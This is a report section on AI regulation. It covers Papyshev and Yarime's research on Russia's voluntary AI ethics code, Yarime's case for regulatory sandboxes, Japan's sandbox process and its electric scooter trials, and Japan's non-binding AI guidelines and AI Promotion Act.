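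### Self-regulation in Russia

Russia is the clearest case of minimal regulation in this research. Papyshev and Yarime studied it through 50 interviews with policymakers, academics and people from AI companies, and published the main results in *The limitation of ethics-based approaches to regulating artificial intelligence* (2022). Russia relied on ethical principles that companies were supposed to apply themselves and that the state could not enforce. Its *AI Ethics Code* is voluntary and covers only civil uses of AI.

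Papyshev and Yarime found that large Russian technology companies had strongly influenced this policy and removed concrete regulatory measures from it. But the government also wanted light rules, because it was trying to protect the local technology sector from sanctions and thought that putting local innovation ahead of consumer protection would benefit the public. Papyshev and Yarime call the result a "regulatory gift" from the government to the industry. They warn that it invites ethics washing, in which companies advertise their principles without changing what they do.

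The interviews also gave reasons why voluntary principles had little effect. In his CV, Papyshev (2023) describes a further paper with Yarime on companies' motives for complying. Some companies put profit first, some knew little about ethics, some faced no credible threat if they ignored the principles, and some found them technically infeasible. Better training might help companies that know little about ethics, but companies would still face no credible threat for ignoring the principles.

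Papyshev studied six Russian cases, from fields including healthcare and the chemical industry, and found that people who worked with AI systems developed informal rules through experience. Such rules may make a system safer to operate, but they do not give customers a way to challenge the company.

The Russian case fits the game-theoretic model well. Russia protected its domestic industry, which should mean low foreign competition. Under the model, strict regulation is then best for consumers, but Russia did the opposite. The description of Game Changer's podcast interview with Chan, *AI and Regulation* (2023), likewise presents Russia as a country where consumer welfare may not be the top priority. However, the case illustrates the model more than it tests it, because the model was based partly on Russia's policy.

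The findings from Russia are also hard to generalise to other countries that use soft law. In a book chapter from the same fieldwork, *The challenges of industry self-regulation of AI in emerging economies* (2023), Papyshev and Yarime themselves point to local conditions such as a lack of civil liberties and close ties between the state and business. Journalists, courts or consumer groups might put more pressure on companies elsewhere. The chapter's suggested remedies are similar: more balanced competition among the groups that try to influence policy, reform of the institutions in which regulators work, and outside checks on how regulators make rules.

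Russia may adopt firmer rules. Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko (2025) report in *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory* that by 2025 Russia was discussing a draft law based on levels of risk. They favour introducing legislation gradually and testing AI under "experimental legal regimes", which Russia already uses widely in transport, health and logistics.

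## What does Yarime's work say about regulatory sandboxes and Japan's non-binding approach to AI?

Papyshev and Yarime's research in Russia suggests that companies may do little about ethical principles that nobody enforces. But officials also struggle to write detailed laws for a technology they do not yet understand. A regulatory sandbox lets them learn from a limited trial before deciding whether to change the rules. Yarime has argued for using sandboxes in smart cities, and Japan has had a national one since 2018. He has published no work devoted to Japan's 2025 law on AI.

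### Yarime's case for sandboxes

Yarime had studied Japanese smart cities for years before he wrote about sandboxes. While he was at the University of Tokyo, he told OpenGov Asia, a news site on public-sector technology, that the idea of a smart city came from the energy sector, where old distribution networks were deteriorating and there was pressure to use energy more efficiently. In *Japan's Experience of Creating Innovation for Smart Cities*, Yarime (2018) then drew lessons for public policy on urban sustainability.

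Yarime's main work on sandboxes is *Governing Data-driven Innovation for Sustainability*, a chapter in a 2020 report on AI in the Asia-Pacific region. The Association of Pacific Rim Universities and ESCAP, a United Nations regional commission, ran the project behind the report. Google's charitable arm funded the project, according to UN ESCAP's *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*.

Yarime argues in the chapter that smart cities need to combine many kinds of data, but that people have good reason to worry about privacy and security. He wants developers to work from an early stage with the people who will use or live with a technology, and to test prototypes with them. A sandbox gives companies and officials a place to do this by trial and error. It has to be flexible, because nobody knows how an innovation will turn out, but also precise enough to hold companies to what society wants.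 He sees the sandbox as a link between the government's plans and entrepreneurs' ideas, and thinks each place should adapt the design to local conditions.

Suppose a bus company wants to use location data from phones to redesign its routes. It could try this with volunteers in one district for three months, which would limit the damage if the trial went badly. Officials could check whether the new routes save time and whether anyone can work out where a particular passenger lives.

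A trial like this still needs rules about data. Yarime discusses data trusts and platforms that leave data in separate databases, ideas that reappear in his later co-authored work on health apps and Shenzhen. He also wants cities to have a clear procedure for reaching agreement among residents, since a city cannot easily ask every person about every use of data.

Yarime returned to the subject at an online panel in November 2020. According to UN ESCAP's *AI for Social Good Summit Report* (2020), he discussed effective and ineffective sandboxes and called for working with the various groups involved in cities to regulate safety and environmental protection.

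The argument is strongest for technologies whose problems show up quickly and in a small area. A three-month trial can show that a delivery robot blocks wheelchairs. It is much less likely to show that a system for allocating housing is slightly biased against one group, because few people from that group may take part. Some effects also appear only when most of a city uses a technology.

### How Japan's sandbox works

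Japan already had two national schemes for companies whose plans ran into regulation. One let a company ask the government whether a rule applied to its plan, and the other let it request a special exception. IFLR's *Japan*, an article in a legal magazine, gives the example of modified delivery bicycles, which the government allowed under safety conditions. It found that they did no harm and made the change permanent. But both schemes assumed that a company already had a definite business model, so they helped completely new ideas less than hoped.

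The sandbox began in June 2018 under a temporary law and became permanent in June 2021. It serves technologies and business models that are difficult to introduce under existing regulations, as the law firm One Asia explains. Okada (2023), in *Japan's Regulatory Sandbox*, a presentation by a Cabinet Secretariat official, describes the process:

1. The applicant consults the government's sandbox team, which helps to prepare the application and talks to the relevant ministries.
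2. The applicant submits a plan to the ministers responsible for the rules in question.
3. The ministers give their view of the plan.
4. A committee of members appointed by the prime minister reviews that view and can make recommendations.
5. The ministers tell the applicant whether they approve.
6. The applicant runs the trial and reports the results, which the government can use when it considers changing the rules.

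The committee gives applicants some protection from a ministry that simply prefers its existing rules. But the ministers still make the decision, and the process does not oblige them to change a rule after a successful trial.

Companies from any industry can apply, as can individuals and foreign companies. Japan's Cabinet Secretariat advises applicants that most trials can last three to six months, though some have lasted a year. The government offers no subsidy, so applicants have to find their own funding.

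Ministers had approved 29 sandbox projects by December 2022, about six a year. By then the scheme for asking whether a rule applies had handled 240, according to Okada, and the scheme for special exceptions had handled 16. Many companies may therefore need a clear answer about existing law more than an experiment.

The sandbox projects included online medical advice, peer-to-peer insurance and electronic property transactions. Only one project on Okada's list, about coffee vending machines, has AI in its name. So Japan has mostly used the sandbox for other technologies.

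### From a campus trial to a new traffic law

One condition for approval in Japan's sandbox is that the trial must not break any existing law or regulation, so applicants have to find a setting where the rule that blocks them does not apply.

Electric scooters are the best-known example. Japanese law treated them as mopeds, and riders needed a driving licence on public roads. In the sandbox trial, people without licences rode shared scooters on university campuses. The licence rule did not apply there because the roads are private, though Okada describes them as similar to public roads.

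After the campus trial, companies tested scooters on selected public roads from October 2020 under the older scheme for special exceptions. Japan's parliament revised the Road Traffic Act in 2022, and since July 2023 people aged 16 or over have not needed a licence to ride scooters with a top speed of 20 kilometres per hour.

So the sandbox can lead to a change in national law, though in this case it took several years and a second round of trials. It is harder to say whether the new law was good. Riding on a campus doesn't test how safe scooters are among lorries, and scooter rental companies had an interest in the result. To judge the policy, the government would also need to compare injuries before and after the change and learn which journeys the scooters replaced.

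Sandboxes in other countries have the same problem. In *Regulatory Sandboxes*, the legal scholar Allen (2025) reviewed the decade since Britain's financial regulator launched its sandbox for financial technology companies. The available evidence suggests that sandboxes help participating companies, but Allen found that it does not show how they affect regulation more broadly or whether the resulting innovation benefits anyone else.

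Allen mainly criticizes sandboxes that combine guidance for companies with looser rules. Japan's version is less risky in that respect because participants have to obey existing law. But a project can still count as a success because a company got the rule change it wanted. Yarime's emphasis on involving residents would help here, provided they can also argue against a change.

### Japan's rules for AI

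A sandbox is most useful when a specific rule blocks a company's plans. Few such rules exist for AI in Japan, except in areas such as medicine and road transport, where older laws apply. The government has relied mainly on soft law. In 2021, an expert group at the economy ministry concluded that Japan did not need binding requirements for AI in general at that stage.

The ministry was also developing agile governance at the time. Under this approach, the government or a company analyses the risks of a technology, sets goals, and designs and implements rules or safeguards to meet them. It then checks the results and revises the safeguards, or the goals if circumstances have changed. A company that introduces a customer service chatbot, for instance, would keep reviewing complaints and change the system when it gave harmful advice.

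The main guidance for companies is the non-binding AI Guidelines for Business, which the economy and communications ministries published in April 2024 and revised in March 2025. The guidelines combine several earlier sets and address AI developers, companies that provide AI services and companies that use those services. They cover safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability, among other topics.

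The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. It is a binding law, but most of its duties fall on the government. It created an AI headquarters, led by the prime minister and including every cabinet minister, and required a national plan for AI, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025. Companies are supposed to cooperate with the government's measures. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and respond with guidance, advice and information, but the Act contains no fines.

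Laws on personal data, copyright, product safety and consumer protection still apply to AI, and some carry penalties. For example, a company that leaks customers' medical records is subject to the privacy law even if the leak involved AI.

### Arguments for and against the approach

The best argument for Japan's approach is speed. Two ministries could revise the business guidelines within a year, whereas the European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. Chatbots became popular midway through, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models to a text designed for narrower systems.

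Soft law may also help officials learn. A company is more likely to describe a failure openly if doing so will not lead to a fine, and the government needs such information to write sensible rules. Smaller companies also avoid the expense of proving they comply with detailed requirements that may soon be out of date.

But a company can also choose not to disclose its failures. Cooperation works best with companies that already care about their reputation, and those that most need supervision have the least reason to volunteer information. Papyshev and Yarime's interviews in Russia point to a similar problem.

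People harmed by AI may also struggle to hold anyone responsible. Suppose a hiring system unfairly rejects an applicant. The business guidelines call for fairness and transparency, but she cannot sue the employer merely for ignoring them. She has to find a law that fits her case and show what the system did, probably without access to it.

The lack of binding rules can also be a problem for companies. An employer that follows the guidelines carefully cannot be sure that a court will consider this sufficient. Agile governance adds to the uncertainty if officials often revise their expectations. A detailed law would still leave some questions open, as the disputes over South Korea's "high-impact" category show, but it would at least establish who has which duties.

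These arguments are compatible with a mix of fixed laws and voluntary guidelines. A government could require a few things by law, such as reporting serious accidents, and leave the technical details to guidelines that it can revise quickly. The accident reports would also give officials better evidence for those revisions.

### What has Yarime said about Japan's approach?

Yarime's support for sandboxes does not mean he supports Japan's AI policy. HKUST lists his publications into 2026, and the University of Tokyo's page *客員准教授 / Visiting Associate Professor 鎗目 雅YARIME, Masaru* includes his work in Japanese, but neither list has a title about the AI Promotion Act. Perhaps the closest in subject is a 2023 paper on adaptive governance with Zhizhao Li, Yuqing Guo and Xun Wu, but it deals with facial recognition in China.

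Yarime's early environmental research covers a case where Japan did use binding rules. In a 2007 article, he compared how Japan and Western Europe dealt with mercury pollution from factories that make chlorine and caustic soda. Japan required its factories to abandon the mercury process, and companies there developed a cleaner one that used ion exchange membranes. European governments mostly limited emissions instead, so many companies added equipment to clean up their waste and kept the old process running.

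The Japanese government also revised its timetable when the first alternative to mercury proved unsatisfactory, which gave companies time to develop the better one. Its policy was therefore binding but adaptable. The comparison with AI is limited, because inspectors can measure mercury much more easily than they can detect an AI company exploiting its customers. But the case is evidence against the assumption that strict rules necessarily hold back innovation.

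### What would the model imply for Japan?

In the 2024 model by Chan, Papyshev and Yarime, minimal regulation never gives consumers the highest actual welfare. They based the model on five jurisdictions that did not include Japan, so applying the result to Japan is an inference rather than their finding.

Japan's regulation is not obviously minimal in the model's sense. Stringency in the model depends on exposing exploitative practices, so a country without fines could count as strict if its officials, journalists and consumer groups regularly uncovered them. The AI Promotion Act lets Japan's government investigate and publish information, but it sets no penalty for companies that refuse to help. If exploitative practices seldom come to light, Japanese consumers would probably benefit from stricter regulation.

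How much stricter Japan's rules should be depends on foreign competition. American chatbots are widely available in Japan, which suggests that Japanese chatbot companies face strong foreign competition and that regulating them strictly would be best for consumers. Lighter rules could be better in markets where Japanese companies face only moderate foreign competition.

Making companies disclose more would be the most direct way to raise stringency in this sense. Japan could, for example, require a company that runs a shopping assistant to tell users when it earns a commission on a recommendation, or to give independent auditors access to the system. Either measure would need some penalty for companies that refused or lied, but Japan would not have to license AI products or copy the EU's law.

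The inference covers only part of Japan's problem. It offers little guidance on how Japan should regulate the American companies whose chatbots its people use. Exposure also does little for the rejected job applicant, who cannot switch to another system because the employer chooses which one to use.
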